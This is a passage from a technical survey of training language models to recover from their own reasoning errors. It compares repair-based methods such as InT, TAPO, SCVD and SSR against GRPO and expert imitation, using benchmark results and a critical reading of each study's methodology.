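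Chen and colleagues tested how wrong feedback affects the teacher's own answers by giving the teacher feedback from another attempt or problem. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a teacher fell from 85.7% to 79.3%, and Olmo's from 78.4% to 76.6%. The largest drop, from 83.0% to 69.3%, was in programming, where the feedback lists the specific tests that failed. More detailed feedback may therefore do more harm when it is wrong.

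To guard against bad guidance, AIR-OPD rejects it if the quote doesn't appear in the response or if a simple text check finds the final answer in the guidance. It also gives extra weight to guidance that leads to a successful retry, although adding this bonus to equal weights raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. A successful retry doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. In the candy example, the second round of guidance supplied the missing count of 8,100 and the corrected total, which left little to do beyond simplifying a fraction.

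A stricter check would compare retries with and without the critique from the same point in the rollout. Maniparambil and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Olmo-3-32B-Think, on 19 problems it had failed to solve in eight attempts. The model succeeded 9.3% of the time when it continued from the quoted error with the critique in view, and 4.3% of the time when it continued from a fixed point with only a prompt to correct the reasoning. Since the starting points differed, the critique's content may not explain the whole gain.

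A trainer could measure the harm from wrong critiques by replacing a known share of the critiques with ones that blame a correct sentence, then comparing the accuracy of the trained policies. If accuracy falls quickly as that share rises, a small model shouldn't critique its own solutions.

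## Repairing a failed solution from the point of the error

The critiques in the previous section reach the policy only through a teacher's probabilities. A trainer can instead write the correction into the training text, so that the policy practises continuing from its own faulty attempts. This resembles DAgger, which collects expert advice in the states the policy reaches. Several groups report gains from such repairs, but in one carefully controlled pilot the policy learned to predict the repairs and was no better at recovering from errors.

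### Turning a failed rollout into training text

Take a made-up problem as an illustration. A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes a quarter of it and then another 30 litres. How much is left? The policy writes:

1. A quarter of 240 is 60.
2. So 60 litres are left.
3. 60 − 30 = 30, so the answer is 30.

The right answer is 150. The first error is in step 2, which treats the amount of water removed as the amount left. Step 3 subtracts correctly from a wrong number, so correcting step 3 alone wouldn't help.

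Next, the trainer decides how much of the attempt to keep. If only step 1 stays, the repair replaces the incorrect step 2 with "The pump removes 60 litres, so 180 are left", and the policy learns to avoid the mistake. If step 2 stays too, the policy learns to recover from the mistake, because the repair continues with a correction: "Wait, 60 litres is the amount removed. 240 − 60 = 180 litres are left."

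To check a repair, the trainer has the policy continue from it and uses a program to test whether the final answer is 150. The trainer should also reject a repair that just gives the answer 150, since a writer who has seen the solution could produce one.

The last choice is which tokens to train on. Raising the probability of the faulty step teaches the mistake along with its correction, so some methods, like S²R, keep that step in the context but exclude it from the loss. Others also exclude the ending, so that the policy isn't trained to finish in one particular way.

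### InT: replacing one step

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), short for intervention training, replaces only the first faulty step of a failed solution. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gets the problem, its own failed rollout and a reference solution. It checks the rollout step by step against the reference, gives the number of the first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually under 200 tokens. The method depends on this comparison being easier than solving the problem. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer.

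They first tested the replacements without training, on 334 problems that the policy had failed in all 128 attempts. The policy wrote 32 continuations per problem from each starting point:

| Continuation starts from | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.07% | 29 |
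| The replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| A replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
| A replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |

Removing the error did not help by itself. Adding the replacement step made success about 22 times as likely, although more than 98% of continuations still failed. Most of that benefit depended on the reference solution, so although the policy writes its own corrections, it needs outside information to write good ones.

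Yang and colleagues started from about 4,500 hard problems and kept the 1,076 on which a replacement step led to at least one success in 32 tries. They fine-tuned the policy on the correct opening plus the replacement step, and left out the ending. In the tank problem, the training text would stop at "so 180 are left".

A comparison on 235 problems supports these choices. The version that Yang and colleagues adopted solved 202 of the problems at least once. Leaving the opening out of the loss reduced the number to 162, perhaps because the fine-tuned policy then wrote different openings that the replacement no longer fitted. Training on the ending as well as the opening and the replacement reduced it to 111, which they attribute to a narrower range of solutions. Keeping replacements that had never led to a success solved only six fewer problems than the adopted version.

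After this fine-tuning, the model trained for 400 steps of GRPO on the hard problems. At the start of ordinary GRPO, every rollout was wrong in more than 80% of the groups on these problems. InT reduced that share more than any other method tested, because it can use a reference solution to build a repair even when every rollout fails. The first two test columns below show accuracy on one try, and the next two show pass@8.

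| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| GRPO with partial solutions as hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| SFT on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| SFT on complete rewrites, then GRPO | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
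| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

InT's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, is over the untrained model. Its gain over GRPO alone is 2.2 points, or about one of the 40 test problems. The benchmark's other 360 problems were part of the pool from which Yang and colleagues drew the training set. Across the four tests, InT leads GRPO by 3.0 points. The lead is 5.5 points in the published average because that average also includes the reward on the training problems.

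SFT on the reference solutions followed by GRPO ended 10.8 points below GRPO alone, and below the untrained model. These solutions were written by people or Gemini, in a style far from the policy's own. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which gave lower pass@k than InT, but they don't report results for that version after GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that copying this kind of solution was a bad start for GRPO, but not how well GRPO would have done after copying an expert's long reasoning.

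### TAPO: keeping the mistake

Huang and colleagues keep the error in the repaired solution. Their method, trajectory-augmented policy optimization (TAPO), builds repairs during GRPO from the policy's latest rollouts. The policy attempts each problem eight times, and a problem qualifies for repair if at least two attempts are correct and at least four are wrong. For up to four of the wrong attempts, the policy receives the wrong attempt and a randomly chosen correct one. It copies the wrong attempt up to and including the first mistake, explains the mistake and finishes the solution. A program scores the final answer.

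As the policy improves, problems it has mastered drop out and harder ones start to qualify, though all-wrong groups never do.

The repairs form their own group because adding them to the original group would increase the penalty on the original wrong rollouts. In the earlier example of two successes in eight, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. Adding four successful repairs makes six successes in twelve, and the advantages become +1 and −1, although the original rollouts have not changed. Huang and colleagues argue that because wrong rollouts tend to be longer, the extra penalty shortens responses and lowers entropy.

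In a separate group of four repairs with three successes, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The original wrong rollout (−0.58) and its successful repair (+0.58) share the same opening and the same mistake. If the two have similar length and weight, their updates nearly cancel on the shared text. The remaining update makes the old ending less likely and the repair more likely. SFT on the repair alone reinforces the mistake because there is no negative update to offset it. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results with SFT.

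TAPO also gives less weight to tokens in a repair that the policy would be unlikely to write. For a token with probability $p$ at a position with entropy $H$, the weight is

$$w=e^{\log p+H}=p\,e^{H},$$

limited to between 0.01 and 10. Suppose the policy gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is about 0.33, so the weights are 1.25 and 0.14. If ten tokens each have probability 0.1, the entropy is 2.30 and each weight is 1. An unlikely token is therefore suppressed only where the policy was confident about something else. This often applies to the phrase that admits the mistake, so TAPO learns less from the moment of noticing an error than from the reasoning that follows.

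Before reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 45,000 examples to teach it to write repairs, a stage they call a cold start. They then trained for about 500 steps and tested with thinking off:

| Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | GRPO | 54.6% | 42.1% | 25.0% |
| Original model | TAPO | 63.1% | 41.3% | 22.7% |
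| Cold start | GRPO | 52.9% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Cold start | TAPO | 62.5% | 46.9% | 31.5% |

TAPO leads GRPO by an average of 4.1 points with a cold start and 1.8 without it. The lead comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, the oldest exam. The two tie on AIME 2025 with the cold start, and TAPO trails GRPO on both newer exams without it.

TAPO's lead over GRPO also depends on the selection rule. Allowing problems with only two wrong rollouts lowered TAPO's three scores to 57.9%, 40.2% and 24.2%, on average 2.1 points below GRPO's. Huang and colleagues compared the rules on the same exams they used to report results, so the best rule's advantage may be partly due to chance.

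The shorter ablations, all from the cold start and all 200 steps long, say more about the repairs themselves:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the cold start | 31.7% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO | 41.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| SFT on the same repairs | 30.6% | 20.2% | 12.3% |
| TAPO with complete rewrites | 42.3% | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| TAPO with the faulty opening kept | 46.7% | 36.5% | 20.6% |

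Training on repairs that kept the faulty opening beat training on complete rewrites by 4.38, 2.71 and 1.87 points on the three tests. Complete rewrites were only 1.1 points better than GRPO on average, so extra correct solutions explain little of TAPO's gain. SFT on the repairs did worse than no further training on all three tests. That run apparently also lacked the ordinary rollouts that TAPO continues to train on, so the loss function may not be the only difference. However, the cold start, which was also SFT on examples that included repairs, raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 23.1% to 31.7%.

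Putting repairs in their own group helped only when failed repairs were included. With successful repairs alone and no down-weighting, the separate group lowered the score from 52.7% to 49.2% on AIME 2024 and from 41.5% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. This may be because TAPO's formula gives every repair an advantage of zero when all the repairs in a group succeed, so the model learns nothing from them. The exception is a lone repair, which gets an advantage of 1. Restoring the failed repairs raised the scores to 57.3% and 45.8%. Down-weighting then added 5.2 points on AIME 2024, 1.1 on AIME 2025 and 10.0 on HMMT.

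Huang and colleagues also had a larger model judge how the policies trained with TAPO and GRPO reached their answers, on problems that both sometimes solved. The share of correct answers reached without any correction was 13.5 to 22.3 points higher with TAPO. Attempts at self-correction also succeeded more often with TAPO, by 11.4 points on AIME 2024, 4.8 on AIME 2025 and 3.0 on HMMT. Practice at repairing mistakes seems to have helped the policy more in avoiding them than in fixing them.

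### More repairs or more correct solutions

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) have a model make eight attempts at each of 3,000 hard mathematics problems. They cut every failed attempt at half its length, without locating the error, and have the same model write five continuations of each. They then fine-tune on the continuations that reach the right answer, with the first half serving as context but excluded from the loss. If the error came after the halfway point, the cut removes it, and the resulting example is an ordinary correct solution written in two parts.

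The baseline is SFT on the model's own correct rollouts. Neither dataset uses an expert, so unfamiliar writing can't explain a difference between them. With 6,000 examples each, training on repairs scored 1.4 points higher on average across seven tests, for both the 7-billion and the 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. However, repairs exist only for problems that the model sometimes fails, so the repair set probably contains harder problems.

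The difference grew with more data. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 30.0% when the number of correct solutions rose from 8,000 to 10,000. Chen and colleagues call this scaling collapse and blame the absence of recovery examples. Their own ablation points elsewhere:

| 10,000 training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
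| Correct solutions | 52.2% | 30.0% | 41.0% |
| First-round repairs | 52.9% | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| First- and second-round repairs | 60.0% | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 repairs | 62.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% |

Second-round repairs start from attempts that the first round of resampling failed to fix. Without them, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 40.0% at 8,000 examples to 33.3% at 10,000, much as it did when training on correct solutions. So fresh, harder examples prevented the decline, rather than learning from repairs in itself, and the run on correct solutions had no such examples. The best result came from mixing repairs with correct solutions.

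### When an expert takes over the attempt

A stronger model can write the repair instead. In on-policy expert corrections, a method for software agents, the student starts the task and an expert takes over partway through. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) place the handover at the student's first complete solution. They work with terminal agents, language models that carry out tasks by typing commands and reading the output.

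They first looked at where ten such agents go wrong. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, but the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they caught. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the checks were right.

In student-conditioned verification distillation (SCVD), the student works until it has a full solution. GLM-5.2 then continues in the same environment, with a temporary instruction to check the work, repair any fault and check again. If the final state passes the official tests, the trainer deletes the instruction and fine-tunes the student on GLM-5.2's part only. If the student's solution was already right, the example teaches the student how to check its work and when to stop.

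Luo and colleagues compared SCVD with copying GLM-5.2's full attempts on the same 7,400 to 7,600 tasks. To test outside the training domain, they used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix bugs in real software.

| Student | Test | Before training | Copying full attempts | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
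| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Copying full attempts improved students' results on the training domain but made them much worse outside it. Every student did better on both tests with SCVD than with copying. About 7.2 points of SCVD's average gain came from what the student did after its first solution. About 5.5 points came from better first solutions, even though the training loss never covered writing them.

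The two methods differ in who begins the attempt and in how much of it the student copies. A further experiment with the 9-billion-parameter student varied only who wrote the first solution. GLM-5.2 always wrote the checking and repair, and the loss covered only that part. The student scored 33.3% when it had written the first solution, 31.5% and 31.8% when the two larger Qwen models had, and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had. This is close to the ideal test of whether a policy needs practice from its own mistakes, and the result suggests that it does. However, the 4.1-point difference between the student's and GLM-5.2's first solutions amounts to fewer than four of the 89 tasks, and the scores with first solutions from the larger Qwen models varied by 4 to 5 points between evaluation runs.

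An expert's repair can be correct and still hard for the student to imitate. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, have DeepSeek-V3.2 write five repairs of a failed attempt and choose among the correct ones with the score

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\log\pi_\theta(c_i\mid x,\,p,\,c_{<i}).$$

Here $p$ is the correct opening, $c$ is the text that continues it and $W$ covers the first eight sentences of $c$. The score is highest for the repair whose first steps are most likely under the student model. Later steps follow from an already corrected position, so they are weaker evidence of whether the student can make the correction.

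On Llama-3.1-8B, this choice averaged 79.0% over five tests of mostly school-level mathematics. Choosing a correct repair at random gave 76.6%, scoring the whole repair gave 77.3%, and ordinary expert solutions to the same problems gave 75.9%. On DeepSeek-Math-7B the order was the same but the selected repairs had a smaller lead, with 80.0% against 79.0% for random repairs and 78.1% for expert solutions.

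### A pilot in which the corrections didn't transfer

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* provides the strongest contrary evidence. Qiu and Agarwal tried to give repair training favourable conditions. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in a failed rollout and wrote an instruction for fixing it without revealing the answer. A copy of the starting model, prompted with the reference solution and this instruction, then wrote four continuations from the error. For each question, Qiu and Agarwal kept the shortest continuation that reached the right answer and made sense without the reference solution.

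This left 100 training questions for Qwen3-4B and 82 for Qwen3-8B, with another 25 and 20 held out. Each run had 48 updates, and SFT on the corrections replaced none, a quarter, half or all of the OPSD updates, depending on the run. The loss covered up to 1,024 tokens of the correction and none of the faulty opening.

| Model and measure | Before training | OPSD only | Half corrections | All corrections |
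|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, loss per token on held-out corrections | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.384 | 0.361 |
| 4B, accuracy from the error | 91.5% | 93.8% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| 4B, accuracy from the question | 88.0% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| 4B, five competition tests | 60.4% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| 8B, loss per token on held-out corrections | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| 8B, accuracy from the error | 86.3% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
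| 8B, accuracy from the question | 87.5% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 8B, five competition tests | 62.5% | 63.5% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

Models trained on more corrections predicted new ones better, but didn't use them to recover from errors. At both sizes, every run with corrections recovered less often than OPSD alone. Training only on corrections lowered the smaller model's score on the competition tests by 7.3 points and the larger model's by 2.4.

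The pilot could hardly have detected an improvement in recovery, because the untrained models already recovered in 86% to 92% of attempts and each held-out question is worth 4 or 5 points. The improvement in prediction was modest. A loss of 0.414 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 66%, and a loss of 0.361 to about 70%. The competition results are much more reliable, because they average 12 attempts per question over five exams and three training seeds.

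### Small data, the loss or the source of the repairs

The studies differ on all three points, so a comparison of their results can't separate the causes:

| Method | Amount of repair data | Information available to the writer | Loss on the repairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InT | 1,076 problems | Reference solution | SFT, followed by GRPO | 3.0 points above GRPO |
| TAPO | New repairs throughout training | The policy's own correct rollout | GRPO | 4.1 points above GRPO |
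| Reflective Recovery, 7B | 6,000 repairs | Only the problem and the failed opening | SFT | 1.4 points above SFT on correct rollouts |
| SCVD | About 7,500 tasks | The student's attempt and the environment | SFT | 4.5 to 8.6 points above copying full attempts |
| Qiu and Agarwal's pilot, 4B | 100 problems | Reference solution and a diagnosis | SFT | 7.3 points below the starting model |

As a control, Qiu and Agarwal tested whether repeated training on a small set had caused the decline. They replaced each correction with the shortest correct solution that the untrained model had written to the same question, and kept everything else the same. The 4B model then lost only 0.7 points on the competition tests, and the 8B model gained 0.9. Repeated training on a small set was therefore not enough to cause the decline.

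A stricter control also kept the faulty openings. The untrained 4B model had recovered correctly from 76 of the 100 openings without seeing the solution. Qiu and Agarwal trained one model on these recoveries and another on the corrections for the same 76 openings, using the same number of tokens for each. The model trained on the recoveries scored 59.5% on the competition tests, and the one trained on the corrections scored 53.2%. Both used the same loss, so the difference comes from the content of the repairs.

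The corrections are probably flawed because a writer who can see the solution doesn't need to search for it. The model hit the length limit in only 0.2% of its responses after training on the corrections, compared with 3.2% after training on its own recoveries. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that training on responses written with access to a solution lowers accuracy.

The writer in InT also sees a solution, but it adds one short step to a rollout that averages nearly 7,000 tokens. In SCVD, a different model writes the entire repair, but it works from commands that the student could also have run. This suggests that using information hidden from the student does more harm than having a different model write the text, though no experiment has varied the two separately.

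The small dataset may still explain why the pilot found no benefit. The pilot trained the model on its own recoveries, which closely resembles Reflective Recovery, but the model's competition score stayed roughly the same. Reflective Recovery improved on its starting model by about 4 points, using 6,000 examples, while the pilot had 76 openings, each repeated about 20 times.

Some evidence also counts against the SFT loss. In TAPO's ablation, SFT on the repairs hurt performance while training with a reward helped, and SCoRe had earlier found that fine-tuning on saved corrections transfers poorly to new mistakes. But SFT worked in Reflective Recovery and SCVD. The pilot also stopped after 48 updates and didn't include the reinforcement learning that followed SFT in InT, so it can't show whether that stage would have turned the learned corrections into better answers.

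The problems also differed in how hard they were for the model being trained. The pilot's 4B model could recover without help from at least three quarters of its training errors, so most of the corrections replaced something it could already do. Before InT's policy got help, it succeeded in fewer than one in a thousand continuations.

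## Choosing between copying and correction for each problem

A trainer can use different kinds of guidance for different problems. The policy's own attempts show on which problems it can already learn from the reward and on which it needs help. Copying an outside expert is easiest to justify on problems that the policy almost never solves.

### The strongest case for an outside expert

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, compared learning from a stronger model's solutions with learning from one's own. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for three rounds, each on solutions to the same 256 problems, with at most one solution per problem. They varied where the solutions came from:

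- gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI, wrote them, and the trainer kept those with the right answer.
- Qwen3-8B wrote them, and the trainer kept those with the right answer, as in STaR.
- Qwen3-8B wrote them, and the trainer kept those that agreed with the majority of eight attempts, without using the known answer.

About 250 solutions per round passed the filter for the teacher and the majority vote each, compared with 205 to 220 for STaR, so the teacher's lead can't come from having much more data. A fourth copy used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning.

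The evaluation used the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026, with 128 attempts at each. Xu and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, as a baseline and tested whether the success rate on each problem was higher after training. When they applied the same test to the untrained model, they found no improvements in any of 11 trials.

| Training | Change in accuracy, by seed | Problems improved, of 22 rarely solved ones |
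|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| Own solutions, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, right answer | +1.8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the majority vote | +1.6 | 1 |

"Rarely solved" means at most five successes in 1,408 attempts. On the ten problems with no successes, the teacher's solutions improved results on five, counting all seeds together, and the forms of self-training together improved results on two. That difference could easily be chance. The result is therefore strong for problems the policy rarely solves but inconclusive for those it never solves. It also comes from short runs on one model, with about 270 updates to a small set of added weights.

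The experiment doesn't compare copying experts with self-correction, because none of the self-trained models learned from a diagnosis of its errors. STaR discards wrong attempts, so a problem with no correct attempt adds nothing to the training data. InT can turn a wrong attempt at such a problem into a training example if it has a reference solution. A fair comparison would add a model trained on corrections of its own errors, using the same problems and number of examples.

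### Sorting problems by what the policy can already do

The number of correct rollouts in a group gives a starting point:

| Correct rollouts | Default | Repair | Expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No update, retest later | No | No |
| Some | GRPO | Optional, if the group has several correct and several wrong rollouts | No |
| None | Check for cut-off responses and bad luck | Yes, if there is a reference solution | If repair fails or there is no reference solution |

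When every rollout for a problem is correct, the reward provides no further training signal, and copying an expert could replace a method that works. The main reason to use an expert solution here is that it might use a different method. These problems are still worth retesting, because a fall in accuracy on them is an early sign that training is damaging the model.

When some rollouts are correct, GRPO can learn by comparing the policy's own successes and failures. Researchers disagree about whether the wrong rollouts should get extra help from a teacher. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) introduces SRPO, which sends each wrong rollout to a teacher that has seen a correct one from the same group. Correct rollouts and all-wrong groups stay in GRPO, so the all-wrong groups get no help. *I-SDPO* instead uses the teacher only when the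 whole group fails, on the grounds that wrong rollouts are useful evidence when there is a success to compare them with.

In tests of Qwen3-8B on four sciences, I-SDPO averaged 70.3%, SRPO 66.0%, teaching on every group 65.7% and GRPO 56.7%. I-SDPO also beat SRPO by 1.4 to 6.8 points at all five settings for how many of the teacher's tokens to keep. But the two methods treat both mixed and all-wrong groups differently, so I-SDPO's lead doesn't show that it's better not to teach on mixed groups. In a separate comparison in the same paper, I-SDPO scored only 68.2% with what seem to be the same settings.

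*DRIFT* also uses a teacher on failed rollouts in mixed groups and reports large gains over GRPO. In *H$^2$SD* (2026), which gives the teacher a hint, swapping the treatment of failed and successful rollouts lowered the model's accuracy below its starting level on all three kinds of task. So if a trainer uses a teacher on mixed groups, it should do so on the failed rollouts.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, the correct answers may all be lucky guesses, so the trainer needs a success rate clearly above chance before treating the problem as partly learned.

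An all-wrong group can also make a problem look harder than it is. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the response limit of gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. The first check is therefore whether the failed responses finished. The second is whether the policy was unlucky, since a policy with a 10% success rate fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. *DRIFT* reduces the effect of chance by keeping a running average of each problem's success rate across passes through the data.

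If the policy really can't solve the problem, repair is usually worth trying before expert text. InT did better than GRPO alone, while fine-tuning on the reference solutions before GRPO did much worse. But most of the very hard problems InT was tested on stayed unsolved, so repair alone often won't be enough.

### Letting the policy carry out an expert's plan

Using expert text only when every attempt in a group is wrong reduces how much the policy copies, but the text may still be unlike anything the policy would write. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a computer from screenshots. Their expert, Agent S2, combines several models and tools, and some of its actions aren't available to the policy.

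Their method, BEPA, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o summarises each of 115 successful expert attempts as a plan.
2. The untrained policy attempts the same tasks with the plan in its prompt. It succeeded on 88, and BEPA stores these attempts.
3. During GRPO, the policy makes eight attempts at each task without a plan. If any succeed, one of them replaces the stored attempt.
4. If all eight fail, the stored attempt replaces one of the failures, which gives the group one success.

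The stored attempt gets a large advantage because it is the only success in its group. BEPA divides the policy's current probability for each stored token by the probability from a slightly older version of the policy, so the ratio starts at 1. Unlike in LUFFY's mixed groups without shaping, unlikely tokens then get nearly the full weight that SFT would give them, so it matters that the stored text contains few of them.

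On 19 tasks, Wang and colleagues measured the share of tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.2. The share was 58% in the expert's original attempts, 32% in those attempts after conversion to the policy's format, 27% in the policy's ordinary attempts, and 11% in the attempts it made from the plans.

| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All 369 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
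| GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% | 23.6% |
| SFT on converted expert attempts, then GRPO | 39.4% | 1.7% | 14.7% |
| LUFFY | 65.4% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| Converted expert attempt after total failure | 66.5% | 1.3% | 23.9% |
| Policy's own attempt from a plan, never replaced | 69.2% | 5.1% | 27.3% |
| BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% | 32.1% |

The methods in the last three rows all intervene only after total failure, so timing can't explain the differences between them. Using converted expert attempts improved performance on the training tasks but made held-out performance much worse. Having the policy carry out the plan avoided most of that loss, and updating the stored attempts produced the gain on held-out tasks. Held-out scores are low partly because most of those tasks had been solved by neither the expert nor the untrained policy. BEPA's gain there is about 11 of 241 tasks.

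### Revealing a solution a little at a time

A plan may give the policy more help than it needs. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of help for each problem. It divides the reference solution into segments and starts with all of them hidden. It reveals one more segment after a pass in which every unaided attempt fails, and hides one after any success.

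The policy uses the visible part to write its own solution. RGPO keeps this solution only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt, then fine-tunes the policy on it, using the original problem without the hint as the prompt. This trains the policy to produce the solution under test conditions.

Phan and colleagues compare this with simply drawing more attempts. If an unaided attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a guided one with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ unaided and $K_g$ guided attempts is

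$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}.$$

With $p$ = 0.01, $s$ = 0.3, and four unaided and four guided attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 77%, compared with about 8% for eight unaided attempts. Guidance produces more successes whenever $s$ is greater than $p$, but the policy doesn't necessarily learn more from them.

A simulation by Phan and colleagues shows why the reward check matters. They gave a policy hard problems with reference solutions that got three of eight kinds of step wrong. GRPO solved none of the new hard problems. Training directly on the references solved 12.8%, and RGPO without its reward check did about the same. Full RGPO solved 99.5% after accepting an average of only 7.4 guided solutions per run. That was enough because the same kinds of step recurred across problems, which may not be true of real mathematics.

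On Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% over four mathematics tests, compared with 19.7% for GRPO, 18.6% for LUFFY and 21.8% for HINT, an earlier method that gives hints. However, once RGPO reveals the whole solution, the policy can pass the reward check by copying the final answer.

### Keeping only steps the policy might take

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, address this weakness by limiting the policy to tokens it might have written without help. They first trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, then collected 197 problems it had failed in all 64 attempts. Their method, Self-Steered Reasoner (SSR), repairs those failures in four steps:

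1. The policy compares a summary of its failed attempt with the reference solution and writes a diagnosis. A second pass removes the final answer and any new numerical results.
2. SSR finds the ten positions where the diagnosis changes the next-token probabilities most, picks one at random and cuts the attempt there.
3. The policy continues with the diagnosis in its prompt, but can use only tokens that had a probability above 0.02 without it.
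4. If the new attempt fails, SSR diagnoses that attempt and repeats, for up to four rounds.

In step 3, the allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities under the guided prompt. An invented example:

| Next token | Without the diagnosis | With it | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "wait" | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| "substitute" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 |

SSR rules out "substitute" and divides the other two guided probabilities by their sum, 0.40. The diagnosis still makes "wait" much more likely, but it can't introduce a step that the policy would hardly ever take.

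SSR solved 147 of the 197 problems with at most 64 continuations each. Using the same 64 continuations on a single correction of each failed attempt solved 102, so making new diagnoses helped.

With the restriction, SSR solved 32% of the problems in one round of 16 continuations per problem, compared with 93% when the guided policy could choose any token. But the unrestricted continuations contained an average of 25 phrases such as "the hint says", compared with 0.02 in the restricted ones, so many of the extra solutions may be poor training text.

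Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the recovered solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning. The best checkpoint averaged 66.8% over three recent competitions, compared with 61.9% for continued reinforcement learning alone. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the scores were 57.4% and 52.2%. When they instead fine-tuned on solutions that the policy wrote with the reference in view, the first model scored 62.0% after further reinforcement learning and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 47.7%. The three competitions have roughly 90 questions in total, so the 4.9-point gain for the first model is four or five questions. All these scores are somewhat too high because the best checkpoints were chosen on the test itself.

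The limit of 0.02 applies to each token separately, so a long solution can still be very unlikely as a whole even if every token is allowed. A trainer can check this by measuring how likely the finished solution is without the diagnosis.

### Withdrawing the teacher as the policy improves

*I-SDPO* chooses between the teacher and GRPO again on every pass through the data, so a problem moves to GRPO as soon as the policy solves it once in a group. The teacher is needed only when every attempt in the group is wrong. This quickly becomes less likely as the policy improves, so no one has to decide in advance when teaching should end.

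The paper uses a simple model to explain why teaching should end at all. Suppose that reward is highest at parameters $\theta^*$, that the teacher's target lies at $\theta^*+b$, and that both losses grow with the square of the distance from these points. Training on the reward loss plus $\lambda$ times the teacher's loss then settles at

$$\theta^*+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b.$$

With equal weights, the policy stops halfway between the two points, where the reward loss is a quarter of what it would be at the teacher's target. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, it stops about 9% of the way to the teacher's target, and the loss is less than 1% of that amount. A constant teacher weight therefore leaves a permanent error unless the teacher's target also maximizes the reward. Real networks don't have such simple losses, so this example only shows what could happen.

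In the experiments, the share of samples going to GRPO rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 in physics and from 0.65 to 0.90 in biology. All-wrong groups in biology fell from about 22% to 3% between steps 50 and 350. These figures are rough, because the GRPO and all-wrong shares should add up to 1 but add up to only 0.87 at step 50. *H$^2$SD* reports a similar drop in all-wrong groups on Sudoku puzzles, from 55.5% to below 20% within 100 steps.

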